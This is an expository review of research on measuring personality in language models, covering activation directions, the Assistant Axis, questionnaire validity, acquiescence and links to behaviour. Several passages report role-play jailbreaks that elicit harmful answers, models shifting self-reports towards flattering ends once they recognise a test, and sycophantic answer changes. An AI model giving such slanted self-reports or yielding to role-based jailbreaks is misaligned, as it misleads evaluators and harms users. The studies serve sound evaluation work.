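Activations might also provide a personality test that depends less on wording than a questionnaire does. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, have a model answer questions while acting out the high pole of a trait, then the low pole, and then under a neutral prompt. If *v* is the direction from the low pole to the high one, and *n* is the difference between the neutral average and the low one, the neutral position is

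*c* = (*n* · *v*) / (*v* · *v*),

which they limit to between 0 and 1. A second language model scores the text at the two poles from 0 to 100, and the final score is

low score + *c* × (high score − low score).

If the poles score 10 and 90 and the neutral activation lies 60% of the way from the first to the second, the model scores 10 + 0.6 × 80 = 58.

Ma and colleagues repeated the measurement with ten sets of questions. They did the same for two reworded questionnaires and for open-ended answers scored by a judge. The table gives the average and standard deviation for three cases.

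| Method | Extraversion, Qwen 2.5 7B | Agreeableness, Qwen 2.5 7B | Neuroticism, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-item questionnaire | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 75.0 ± 5.9 | 42.5 ± 10.4 |
| 120-item questionnaire | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 88.5 ± 4.2 | 30.6 ± 8.9 |
| Judged open-ended answers | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 93.3 ± 0.7 | 12.1 ± 3.1 |
| Activations | 42.9 ± 2.5 | 93.4 ± 0.7 | 32.1 ± 1.1 |

The activation scores were the most stable throughout, although for agreeableness they were hardly more stable than the judged answers. Stability doesn't show that the scores are accurate, since a test that gave every model a score of 50 would be perfectly stable. The methods also give different estimates of how neurotic Llama is, and the study has no independent measure of behaviour to show which is right.

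The score also depends on how the model plays the two poles. If it played extraverts more theatrically, the high pole would move further away and the neutral position would look more introverted, even if the model's ordinary behaviour stayed the same. A projection also ignores everything off the line between the poles, so a neutral activation may resemble neither. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the neutral condition may not lie on that line. The experiment shows that a model's position between two acted poles can be decoded repeatably, but it doesn't test whether that position affects what the model does.

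### The Assistant Axis

In their study of the Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues mapped the characters that a model can play, rather than starting from traits. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five instructions for each role. They then averaged the activations for each role, keeping full and partial performances separate, and ran a principal component analysis on the averages.

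Beckmann and Butlin found that explaining 70% of the variance took 4 components for Gemma, 8 for Qwen and 19 for Llama. These numbers are small for activations with thousands of dimensions, but they differ too much to support any fixed number of personality dimensions. The components also capture only differences between roles. In ordinary conversations, they accounted for 19 to 34% of the variation in activations, and much of the rest probably reflects topic and grammar.

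The largest component was similar in all three models. Bards and ghosts were at one end, and evaluators and consultants were at the other, very near the model's default assistant character. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the default assistant minus the average over all roles. When they steered Qwen away from the assistant and told it to be an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo instead of saying that Alibaba had developed it. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

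They also tried a gentler intervention called activation capping, which acts only when the model strays too far from the assistant. With *v* as the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ as the lowest position allowed, the rule is

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0).

If τ is 5, an activation at position 3 moves to 5 and one at position 7 stays at 7. Lu and colleagues set τ at a typical value for the assistant and applied the cap to several neighbouring layers of Qwen and Llama. They tested it on prompts that trick a model into harmful answers by giving it a villainous role. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of general ability. They chose the best of many settings, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic.

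Capping is better evidence that the models normally use this axis than adding a large vector would be, because it removes a departure from the assistant persona that the prompt caused. The harmful answers apparently depended on that departure. The axis also tracked changes that nobody had deliberately caused. In simulated conversations, all three models stayed near the assistant persona when helping with code but drifted away from it when users described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature.

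However, the axis measures how far a role is from the assistant, not how bad its character is. The angel and demon roles are about equally far away, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

### Straight lines and curved surfaces

All these methods assume that personality varies along straight lines in activation space. Lu and colleagues consider this assumption "likely flawed" for the assistant character, and *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) argues that characters lie on a curved surface.

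Suppose three characters lie at (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), with many others on the semicircle that joins them. The straight path from the first to the last is 2 units long and passes through (0, 0), where there are no characters. The path along the semicircle is about 3.14 units long and passes through characters all the way. A model steered to the middle of the straight path might therefore behave incoherently.

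Xu and colleagues recorded activations for about 2,000 characters in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and estimated that the surface has 15 to 23 dimensions. This is compatible with the 4 to 19 components in the Assistant Axis study, which count straight axes rather than dimensions of the surface. The semicircle, for example, has one dimension because one number is enough to locate a character on it, but describing it takes two straight axes. The components also left out 30% of the variance, and the two studies used different models and characters.

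To test whether the curve matters, Xu and colleagues had each character respond to 150 situations. They then formed trios of a character, another that behaved similarly and a third that behaved very differently. A good measure of distance should put the similar character closer to the first. In Llama 3.1 8B, straight-line distance did so in 62.1% of trios and distance along the surface in 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the improvement is unrelated to curvature, since giving more weight to directions in which characters rarely differ raised the straight-line figure to 64.3%.

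The third character in each trio differed in behaviour at least three times as much as the second did, so even 68.2% is a modest result. Activations averaged over 40 questions predict only roughly how a character will behave, whichever distance measure a researcher uses.

Curved paths helped most when steering between characters whose two distances differed a lot. For pairs in nearly flat regions, straight and curved paths worked about equally well. Human judges rated the dialogues' naturalness at an average of 3.82 out of 5 with curved paths and 3.41 with straight ones. Straight paths therefore seem adequate for modest changes to one trait, and Blas and colleagues found that the steered trait usually rose or fell almost in proportion to the steering strength. Straight paths are less reliable for turning one character into a very different one. Nobody has tested this in larger models.

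### Whose personality the directions represent

A direction for extraversion could represent the model's own character, a role it is playing or a person it is reading about. The table lists the source of each study's activations and the strongest conclusion its results support.

| Study | Whose personality the activations reflect | Conclusion supported |
|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Characters that the model acts out or reads about | Decodable |
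| Chen and colleagues | The model told to show or avoid a trait | Causally effective, with some evidence of use after further training |
| Frising and Balcells | Roles based on written descriptions | Decodable, and causally effective in forced choices |
| Blas and colleagues | The model speaking in the first person | Causally effective in short open-ended answers |
| Ma and colleagues | The default character, placed between two acted poles | Decodable |
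| Lu and colleagues | 275 roles and the default assistant | Causally effective, with some evidence of normal use |
| Xu and colleagues | About 2,000 assigned characters | Decodable and causally effective |

Most of the directions come from a model playing roles, so they mainly represent how it portrays a trait. Researchers can still use them to learn something about the model's default character by locating it among those roles, as Lu and colleagues did. But an assistant near the "calm" end of a direction is calm only compared with the other characters the model portrays.

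Other research suggests that such directions follow whichever character is active. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study in which Gilg and colleagues examined a direction that tracks how much a model favours a task. In the default assistant, its value was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, but when the model took on an evil character, the value for phishing was high. A reading therefore gives the current character's preferences, which may not be the default assistant's.

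Beckmann and Butlin also ran two small experiments on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation in which a user gradually leads it to claim that it is conscious. In one, they capped the Assistant Axis only while Qwen was writing. Its replies stayed close to the assistant, but its activations while it read the user's messages hardly changed. Beckmann and Butlin infer that the axis represents the user during the user's turns and Qwen's character during its own, in which case an average over a whole conversation would mix the two.

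The other experiment tested whether Qwen's character depends on what it stored earlier. As a model writes, it uses activations, which are numbers it saved when processing previous words. Beckmann and Butlin shifted only the activations for Qwen's own earlier words, by about 15% along the Assistant Axis, and left the text of the conversation unchanged. They then asked Qwen ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the shift and a language model every time with it. If Qwen had worked out its character from the text alone, the shift should have made no difference. The stored activations therefore seem to help maintain a character from one reply to the next, at least in this conversation.

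## What a model's own questionnaire answers measure

Most published claims about a model's own character come from its questionnaire answers, not its activations. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023 preprint; revised version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) makes the strongest case for trusting such answers. Its evidence is good, but nearly all of it concerns characters that the models had been told to play.

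### A sample of respondents made from one model

Psychologists validate a questionnaire on a group of people because reliability and correlations describe differences between respondents. A model that always gets the same prompt counts as only one respondent, so Serapio-García and colleagues varied the prompt. They told the model to match a short biography, such as that of someone who likes to remodel homes, and then asked it to rate one item. They combined 50 biographies, 5 instructions and 5 response formats, and treated each of the 1,250 combinations as a respondent.

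Each respondent rated 419 items from the 300-item IPIP-NEO, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and eleven tests of related matters, such as aggression and creativity. The model saw each item separately, so its earlier answers could not influence later ones.

The 18 models came from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, the newest being GPT-4o, from 2024. Training a model to follow instructions greatly increased reliability. Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters had alphas between −.55 and .67 before such training, while Flan-PaLM, the trained version of the same size, had reliabilities in the mid to high .90s. With sixty items per trait, however, an alpha of .95 requires an average correlation between items of only .24.

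The researchers then checked convergent validity (whether two scales for the same trait correlate strongly) and discriminant validity (whether scales for different traits correlate much less). The last column below is calculated from their figures, using the absolute value of each correlation.

| Model | Same trait on the two questionnaires | Different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, before instruction training | .00 | .02 |
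| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .82 | .43 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .56 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .42 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .39 |

Correlations of .90 between two differently worded questionnaires are impressive. The scores also related to the other tests roughly as human scores do. In Flan-PaLM 540B, for example, conscientiousness correlated .74 with valuing achievement. But different traits correlated with each other more strongly than we would expect in people. In Topolewska and colleagues' Polish sample, the three correlations between neuroticism, extraversion and conscientiousness were at most .24 in size. The model's sample of 1,250 respondents is less varied than it looks, because 25 respondents share each biography.

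Serapio-García and colleagues also tried to set traits directly. They described the character with adjectives from a list of 104, such as "talkative" or "silent", and added qualifiers like "a bit" and "extremely" to create nine levels for each trait. Scores followed the requested level closely in 11 of 12 models. Between the lowest and highest levels, Flan-PaLM 540B's typical score moved by 3.67 points out of a possible 4. Setting all five traits at once was harder, but scores for the same model and GPT-4o still shifted by at least 2.5 points on average.

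### What varied prompts leave out

These results show that a capable model reads the items coherently and that the questionnaire detects a change of character. A developer could use the questionnaire to check whether an instruction to sound more outgoing has worked. The results are much weaker evidence about the character a model shows when nobody assigns it one.

One reason is that correlations don't reflect what all respondents have in common. Suppose three characters score 2, 3 and 4 on each of two extraversion scales, so the scales correlate perfectly. If the model's default habits add half a point to every score on the first scale, those scores become 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and the correlation is still 1. The default character is part of what the 1,250 profiles share, so the evidence of validity doesn't apply to it.

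*Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli, 2023) compares the method to having one person take a test in many different roles and then declaring the test valid. The comparison is apt because the answers would show what that person knows about other people but little about the person's own character.

The same limit applies to a test in which Serapio-García and colleagues had four models write social media posts in character and a separate program rate the personality in the posts. These ratings correlated .67 on average with the models' questionnaire scores, compared with .38 in human studies. But the same prompt produced the posts and the questionnaire answers, so a model told to be extremely anxious will write anxious posts and give anxious answers regardless of how it behaves without that instruction.

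### The missing five factors

If a questionnaire measures the same traits in models as in people, its items should group the same way in both. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. Each model answered a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as 100 short personas. In human data, the items for each trait load on a separate component, with the reversed items at its opposite end. None of the three models produced this pattern. GPT-4 came closest, with some separation between ordinary and reversed items.

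A confirmatory factor analysis, which tests a grouping specified in advance, gave a comparative fit index of .58 at best for GPT-4, .32 for Llama 2 and .36 for GPT-3.5. The researchers wanted at least .95, but their human comparison, which used a different questionnaire, reached only .71. The strict five-factor model therefore describes people poorly too, and failing to meet the standard proves little by itself. GPT-4 and Llama 2 had alphas of .85 to .94 despite their disordered structure, which is more informative because it means a high alpha can't show that a scale measures the intended trait.

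Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours*, also failed to recover the five factors from OpenAI models that had been given personas. Serapio-García had also worked on the favourable study. Later models did better when given records of real people. The digital twins in Zhang and Ma's study often reproduced the five groups of items, although the strength of the loadings never matched that found in people.

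In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo two questionnaires about 400 times each, without personas. They varied only the temperature, which controls randomness. One questionnaire covered the six HEXACO traits and the other covered dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. For comparison, 365 British adults filled in both.

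People's answers to the HEXACO questionnaire grouped largely as expected, but in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, whichever trait they belonged to. Average scores alone would have been misleading, because GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, but its runs with higher cruelty also tended to have higher honesty and humility (a correlation of .40, against −.33 in people).

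However, the 401 runs of one model differ only through random choices between words, while the Big Five describe lasting differences between people. If one person took the test 401 times, the variation would come from slips and passing moods, and nobody would expect to find five factors in it. A model with a perfectly stable character would show no variation. GPT-4 Turbo came close, rejecting every statement about cruelty in the same words every time, so the researchers had to leave it out of the factor analysis. They acknowledge the problem but argue that the correlations between traits should still have the expected signs. That doesn't follow, because one respondent's day-to-day variation need not resemble the differences between people.

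### Agreeing with opposite statements

The factor of reversed items points to a simpler problem, that models often agree with both a statement and its opposite. Sühr and colleagues measured this tendency, called acquiescence, on a 50-item Big Five questionnaire by converting the scores of the reversed items and subtracting their average from the average of the ordinary items. A model that answers 4 to both "Am the life of the party" and "Don't talk a lot" scores 4 on the first and, after conversion, 2 on the second, which gives a bias of 2.

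The average bias was close to zero across about a million human respondents. It was 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and 0.6 for GPT-4, still higher than that of 89% of people. All three models date from 2023, and newer models might not have this bias.

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) found that it has shrunk but not disappeared. They gave the IPIP-NEO to 56 models in their default state, with one item per conversation, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Treating each model as one respondent avoids both the personas and the repeated runs. It is also the only way to find out whether the test distinguishes one model from another, a question Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) raise in *Personality Without Persons*.

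Meyer and colleagues separate the trait from the bias with two formulas. If *F* is a model's average answer to the ordinary items and *R* its average answer to the reversed items before conversion, then on a five-point scale

trait = 3 + (*F* − *R*)/2 and bias = (*F* + *R*)/2 − 3.

Here are two invented models answering a neuroticism questionnaire.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items (*F*) | 3.6 | 2.6 |
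| Reversed items (*R*) | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Trait | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Bias | .5 | −.5 |
| Neuroticism from ordinary items only | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Neuroticism from reversed items only | 2.6 | 3.6 |

The models are equally neurotic, but a researcher who used only the ordinary items would find A one point more neurotic than B, and one who used only the reversed items would find the opposite.

Across many respondents, *F* and *R* should correlate negatively if traits cause most of the differences and positively if bias does. For neuroticism, the correlation was −.82 in people and +.68 in models. If ρ is this correlation, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance, which is 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the variance in people and 81–90% in models. Some models tended to agree with everything and others to disagree with everything, so training models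 to be agreeable can't be the whole explanation.

Bias also explains the misleading alphas. Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of risk-taking and found that the average correlation between a measure's items depended almost entirely on its share of reversed items (*r* = −.95, compared with −.41 in people). When all or nearly all items were worded in the same direction, the models' alphas were .85 to .96. When half were reversed, the items hardly correlated, and some alphas were negative.

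Flan-PaLM's high alphas on the IPIP-NEO can't have arisen in this way, because 40 to 60% of the items for each trait are reversed. A model's answers about extraversion or anxiety vary with the character it is assigned, while models without an assigned character differ from one another mainly in how readily they agree.

The 84% is the share of the differences between models that comes from bias, not the share of any one model's score. If developers train their assistants towards much the same character, even a modest bias will account for most of the remaining differences. The sample consisted mostly of open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In the ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, the typical bias matched the human median for agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice the median for openness and extraversion. These models can probably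 give fairly balanced answers to a balanced questionnaire, but a questionnaire with few reversed items is still a poor way to compare them with other models.

### Changes of format and language

A good questionnaire should also give similar scores when its layout changes. Gupta and colleagues tested ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2 in 2023, using three prompts from earlier studies. One prompt labelled the answers with letters, another labelled them with numbers, and the third asked for a rating from 1 to 5. In most comparisons, the scores for all five traits differed significantly between prompts. Reversing the order of the answers also changed the models' scores, though it does not change people's scores.

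Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested GPT-3.5 in 2,500 settings, combining five instructions (including the three that Gupta and colleagues had used), five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of answer label and two answer orders. The scores mostly clustered. For each trait, the standard deviation across settings was .3 or .4 points, compared with .7 to .9 between people. Scores were also stable when they repeated the test every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024.

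The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. A shift of .3 points can be statistically significant and still be small compared with the differences between people. But human differences are a generous benchmark, since the tests are meant to distinguish models. Suppose a model's openness score varies with a standard deviation of .3 across settings. If models differed as much as people do (a standard deviation of .7), then .49/(.49 + .09) = 84% of the variance in their scores on a randomly chosen setting would reflect real differences between models. If they differed by only .3, the share would be 50%, and comparing two models tested in different formats would be nearly useless.

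Some of the shifts probably come from misreading the scale. One of Gupta and colleagues' prompts defines 1 as agreement and 5 as disagreement, and ChatGPT's scores changed a lot when they switched the two. Huang and colleagues found 77 outlying results, nearly all in Arabic or Chinese with numbered answers that ran from agreement to disagreement. A model that misses this instruction and writes 5 to express agreement will appear to have the opposite personality. Scores based on activations, such as those of Ma and colleagues, avoid this mistake.

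Apart from those outliers, language made little difference to GPT-3.5's average scores. Studies that compare languages also have to rule out translation errors. Google Translate turned "a little agree" into Korean for "hardly agree", and Huang and colleagues had to correct it by hand. Otherwise, the error could have been mistaken for a difference in the model's personality when it answered in Korean.

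### Answers that make the model look good

Reversed items protect against acquiescence but not social desirability. A model that presents itself as calm, or has merely learned to give a calm person's answers, will agree that it is relaxed and disagree that it has mood swings. These answers are consistent with each other, so Meyer and colleagues' formulas count them as part of the trait.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues detected this by changing how many of a questionnaire's 100 items a model saw at once (*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, 2024). The table shows GPT-4's average scores.

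| Trait | One item at a time | Twenty at once | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | .89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

Every trait moved towards its desirable end. When the models answered ten items at once, the average shift was 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, .98 for Llama 3, .62 for Claude 3 Opus and .18 for Llama 2. Newer and larger models generally shifted more, although all of them are now at least two years old.

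Acquiescence can't explain the whole effect. When Salecha and colleagues reversed every item, the scores still moved towards the desirable ends, by .54 standard deviations instead of 1.22, although growing agreement should have pushed them the other way.

The researchers' explanation is that the models recognise a personality test and adjust their answers. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality questionnaire more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a test, while showing it only one item, shifted its answers about as much as showing it five items at once. This is fairly good evidence that recognition matters, because the model had no earlier answers to stay consistent with.

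It is less clear which scores are biased. When GPT-4 saw one item at a time, its scores were mostly close to 3, the neutral answer, which may reflect a tendency to avoid taking a position rather than accurate self-description. Developers also train assistants to be patient and conscientious, so a flattering self-description could be accurate. Checking whether it is would require comparing the model's answers with its behaviour.

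### One component across 45 questionnaires

These habits affect many traits at once, so they should show up when models answer questionnaires on very different subjects. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on topics such as personality, anxiety, empathy, inner speech, political attitudes and well-being. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model was given one item at a time, under a neutral prompt that didn't tell it to answer as a person or as an AI.

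The researchers reduced each questionnaire to one score per model. They weighted each item by how strongly it loaded on the first factor or component in the models' own answers, rather than following the official scoring key. In a principal component analysis of the 45 scores, the first component explained 47.1% of the variance and the second explained 12.0%. If the scores were unrelated, the first component would explain about 8% by chance.

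The invented answers below show how one tendency can look like differences on many traits. Model A answers as though it had experiences, and model B does not.

| Statement | What the scale is meant to measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| I often feel nervous | Anxiety | 4 | 2 |
| Other people's sadness hurts me | Empathy | 4 | 2 |
| I hear a voice in my head when I read | Inner speech | 4 | 2 |
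| I get lost in daydreams | Inattention | 4 | 2 |

A psychologist might describe A as sensitive, troubled and distractible, and B as calm and rather cold, but these differences all have the same cause. Reversed items would not help, since B would agree that it rarely feels nervous. If many models differed in this way, their scores for anxiety and empathy would correlate even if the two traits were unrelated. The correlations would not need to be very strong to produce a large first component. If every pair of the 45 scores correlated .46, the first component would explain (1 + 44 × .46)/45 = 47% of the variance.

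Plisiecki and colleagues propose that their component reflects something like the difference between A and B, along with social desirability. Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties: how much the item concerns inner life, observable behaviour, or beliefs about the world, how much it depends on human circumstances, how pleasant its content is, and how good agreeing with it makes the respondent look. For 289 of the items, the researchers compared these ratings with the correlation between the models' answers to the item and their scores on the component.

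Models that scored high on the component gave higher answers to items about inner life and lower answers to socially desirable ones. In a regression with all six properties, the standardised weights were .23 for inner life and −.41 for social desirability, and the other four were not distinguishable from zero.

Together, the six properties explained 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were associated with the component. This figure is not a share of the 47.1%. Some of the unexplained variation must be noise, because the models answered at a temperature of 1 and gave the same answer to a repeated item only 70.5% of the time.

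A comparison of prompts also supports the inner-life interpretation. When the researchers told the models to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed with one another much less, and some of the largest drops were on items about mental imagery, inner speech and feeling another person's pain. A score that gave most weight to the items with the largest drops correlated .86 with the component. But both scores came from the same neutral answers, so a high correlation was likely. Items about persistence and dress were also among those with the largest drops.

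Acquiescence may also be part of the component, but the direction of the response scales makes this harder to judge. Seven of the ten items with the strongest negative correlations, including "I often act on the spur of the moment", come from the BIS/BAS scales, a questionnaire whose standard response scale runs from 1 ("very true for me") to 4 ("very false for me"). If the models saw that version and the researchers did not convert the answers, a negative correlation means that models high on the component agreed more. Those models would be agreeing that they are impulsive, easily hurt and worried, which fits both claims to inner experience and a habit of saying yes. Mixed scale directions would also weaken the link with the six ratings, so 22.1% might be too low. Calculating Meyer and colleagues' bias score for the same 50 models would show how much of the component is acquiescence.

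The study also has no human sample for comparison. Many of the questionnaires concern distress or coping with it, and these would correlate in people too, so human answers might also produce a large first component, though probably with a different meaning.

Even so, the result makes it risky to interpret a model's score on any one of these questionnaires as a trait. The empathy questionnaire had an absolute correlation of .95 with the component, so its score adds little information about a model beyond the component score. A high component score is also no evidence of consciousness, because it is based on the model's own answers about itself.

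Plisiecki and colleagues suspect that the component comes from training models to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human. But two models from the same developer, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 1.42 and −10.34, a gap of about 64% of the full range across the 50 models, so a consistent company policy on self-description is an unlikely cause. The researchers suggest testing open models at successive stages of their training to see when the component appears.

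## Whether a model's self-description predicts its behaviour

A model's empathy score may mostly reflect its general way of answering questionnaires, but the score would still be useful if it predicted how the model treats a distressed user. Psychologists say a test has criterion validity when its scores correlate with something that matters outside the test, called the criterion. For a conscientiousness scale, this might be supervisors' ratings of employees' work. The criterion for a language model is usually its behaviour on a task or in ordinary conversation.

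### Coherent profiles, unrelated behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve instruction-trained models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour to reach a goal. The models ranged from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models also did four kinds of task adapted from psychological research.

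| Task | What the model does | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earn points and bad ones cost them | Number of cards |
| Sycophancy | Answers a moral dilemma, then answers again after a user takes the opposite view | Share of answers that change to match the user |
| Honesty | Answers factual questions and rates its confidence twice | Whether confidence matches accuracy, and whether the two ratings agree |
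| Implicit bias | Assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups | How far the choices follow stereotypes |

In six small models tested before and after instruction training, the training made Big Five questionnaire scores 40% less variable. After training, self-regulation scores rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism, as they do in people.

The same answers poorly predicted how the models behaved on the tasks. Only about 24% of the relations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Of the individual models Han and colleagues tested, only the largest Qwen model did better than chance, with 82% of its relations in the human direction. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but had little or no consistent effect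 on how often they gave in to the user.

Other criteria give similar results. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared tests of sexism, racism and moral views with behaviour on related tasks, and found weak or negative correlations. For sexism and racism, the models that behaved with the most prejudice tended to score lowest for it on the tests.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared eight open models' questionnaire results with their likely replies to everyday requests. Using 104 real queries with five possible replies each, they calculated how likely each model was to give the replies associated with each Big Five trait, then ranked the five traits for each model. Agreement between this ranking and the one from the 44-item Big Five Inventory averaged only .26, whereas the full inventory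 and a ten-item version agreed at .77. In people, questionnaire scores did predict which replies someone would identify with, so the questionnaires and the replies are related in principle. But a ranking of only five traits is a crude measure, and the agreement for single models ranged from −.50 to .90.

### Whether the Big Five are too broad for the job

Several of the same researchers later questioned what the earlier result meant. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that broad traits predict specific behaviour weakly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. A correlation of .20 accounts for 4% of the variation in behaviour. If scores follow a bell curve, knowing which of two randomly chosen people scores higher on the trait correctly predicts which one shows more of the behaviour 56% of the time. Agreeableness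 may therefore be too broad a trait to predict whether a model changes its mind about a moral dilemma.

A broad trait does better when researchers average many acts. Suppose a trait correlates .20 with each of twenty acts, and the acts correlate .10 with one another. The correlation between the trait and the average act is then

(20 × .20) / √(20 + 20 × 19 × .10) = .53.

A trait can therefore be useful even if it only weakly predicts single acts. A fair test of whether self-description predicts behaviour needs either many acts or a questionnaire about the particular act.

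Another problem with the earlier study is that Han and colleagues estimated the relations between self-description and behaviour separately for each model, so the variation came from three system prompts (general instructions that precede a conversation), three temperatures and three repetitions. If a model's character were stable across these, its scores would barely vary, leaving almost nothing to correlate. The same problem applies to Peereboom and colleagues' repeated runs of a single model.

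### Questions about one particular behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues compared the Big Five with the Theory of Planned Behavior, which psychologists use to predict particular actions. According to this theory, people form an intention based on their attitude to the action, how much control they think they have over it and the social pressure they feel. In human studies, intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47.

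The researchers wrote questions that name the action, the situation and the period. In one, the model rates its intention to stick to a loss-averse strategy for the next 20 rounds of the card game. Each task had two strategies, which for sycophancy were using independent judgement and deferring to the user when uncertain. Eleven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, answered questions about one strategy and then did the task in the same conversation, without being told to act on their answers. With 27 settings and two strategies, each model supplied about 54 observations per task.

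The table shows average correlations within a model. The first three columns of figures use intention, except for honesty, where they use attitude. The last column uses the better of the two Big Five traits that the researchers considered relevant to each task.

| Task | Specific items, same conversation | Specific items, separate conversations | Separate conversations with personas | Big Five, same conversation |
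|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .10 | .06 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .09 | .06 |
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .38 | .07 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | −.63 | −.03 |

For the three tasks under deliberate control (all but implicit bias), the specific items averaged .40 in the same conversation, close to the human figure. The confidence intervals for the Big Five results reach only about .20, which is low even by the modest human standard.

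The comparison was unequal, however. When the researchers repeated the Big Five questionnaire under the same setting in another conversation, the variation within a model hardly reproduced, with correlations of .01 to .10, and differences that random can't predict much. The specific items also asked about two opposing strategies, which a model may endorse to very different degrees, while the Big Five items were the same throughout. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry and consider it part of what makes specific items useful.

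The scoring also affects what the .40 correlation means. The researchers measured how far behaviour conformed to whichever strategy the questions had named. Suppose a model rates independent judgement 6 out of 7 and deferring 3, and changes 10% of its answers to match the user whichever strategy the questions name. Its behaviour conforms 90% to independence and 10% to deferring. The higher rating goes with the higher conformity, so the correlation is positive even though the behaviour never changed. Here the model states its preference correctly, but its ratings don't predict how its behaviour varies.

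Except in risk-taking, most observations formed two clusters, one for each strategy. In those cases, a model's 54 observations contain little more information than a comparison of two averages, so the published confidence interval for the correlation of .40 (.37 to .43) is much too narrow. Risk-taking had the lowest correlation of the three but gives the clearest evidence that behaviour varied with intention. Its correlation rose to .46 when the researchers compared the change in a model's intention between the two strategies with the change in the number of cards it turned over.

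The same scoring may explain the negative result for implicit bias. If a model rates unbiased sorting 6 and fast, intuitive sorting 3 but follows stereotypes 90% of the time, it is scored as conforming 10% to the strategy it prefers and 90% to the other. Kocielnik and colleagues compare the result to people whose effort to suppress a bias makes it stronger. A simpler explanation is that the models endorse fairness but produce stereotyped associations regardless of what the questions contain. Consistent with this, bias scores barely changed between strategies. When the researchers used the bias scores directly, a larger difference in intention went with slightly more bias (.16), which is only weak evidence that good intentions make bias worse.

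### Asking and acting in separate conversations

Kocielnik and colleagues also asked the questions in one conversation and ran the task in another, because developers can't count on the questionnaire being part of every conversation with users. With the two separated, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between their answers and their behaviour across the tasks.

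Sycophancy changed most because the questionnaire had been altering the behaviour it was supposed to predict. The table gives averages across models.

| What came before the task in the same conversation | Cards turned over | Answers changed to match the user |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about avoiding losses, or about independent judgement | 8.1 | 0% |
| Questions about seeking gains, or about deferring | 18.9 | 43% |
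| The Big Five Inventory | 13.2 | 17% |
| Nothing | 8.9 | 55% |

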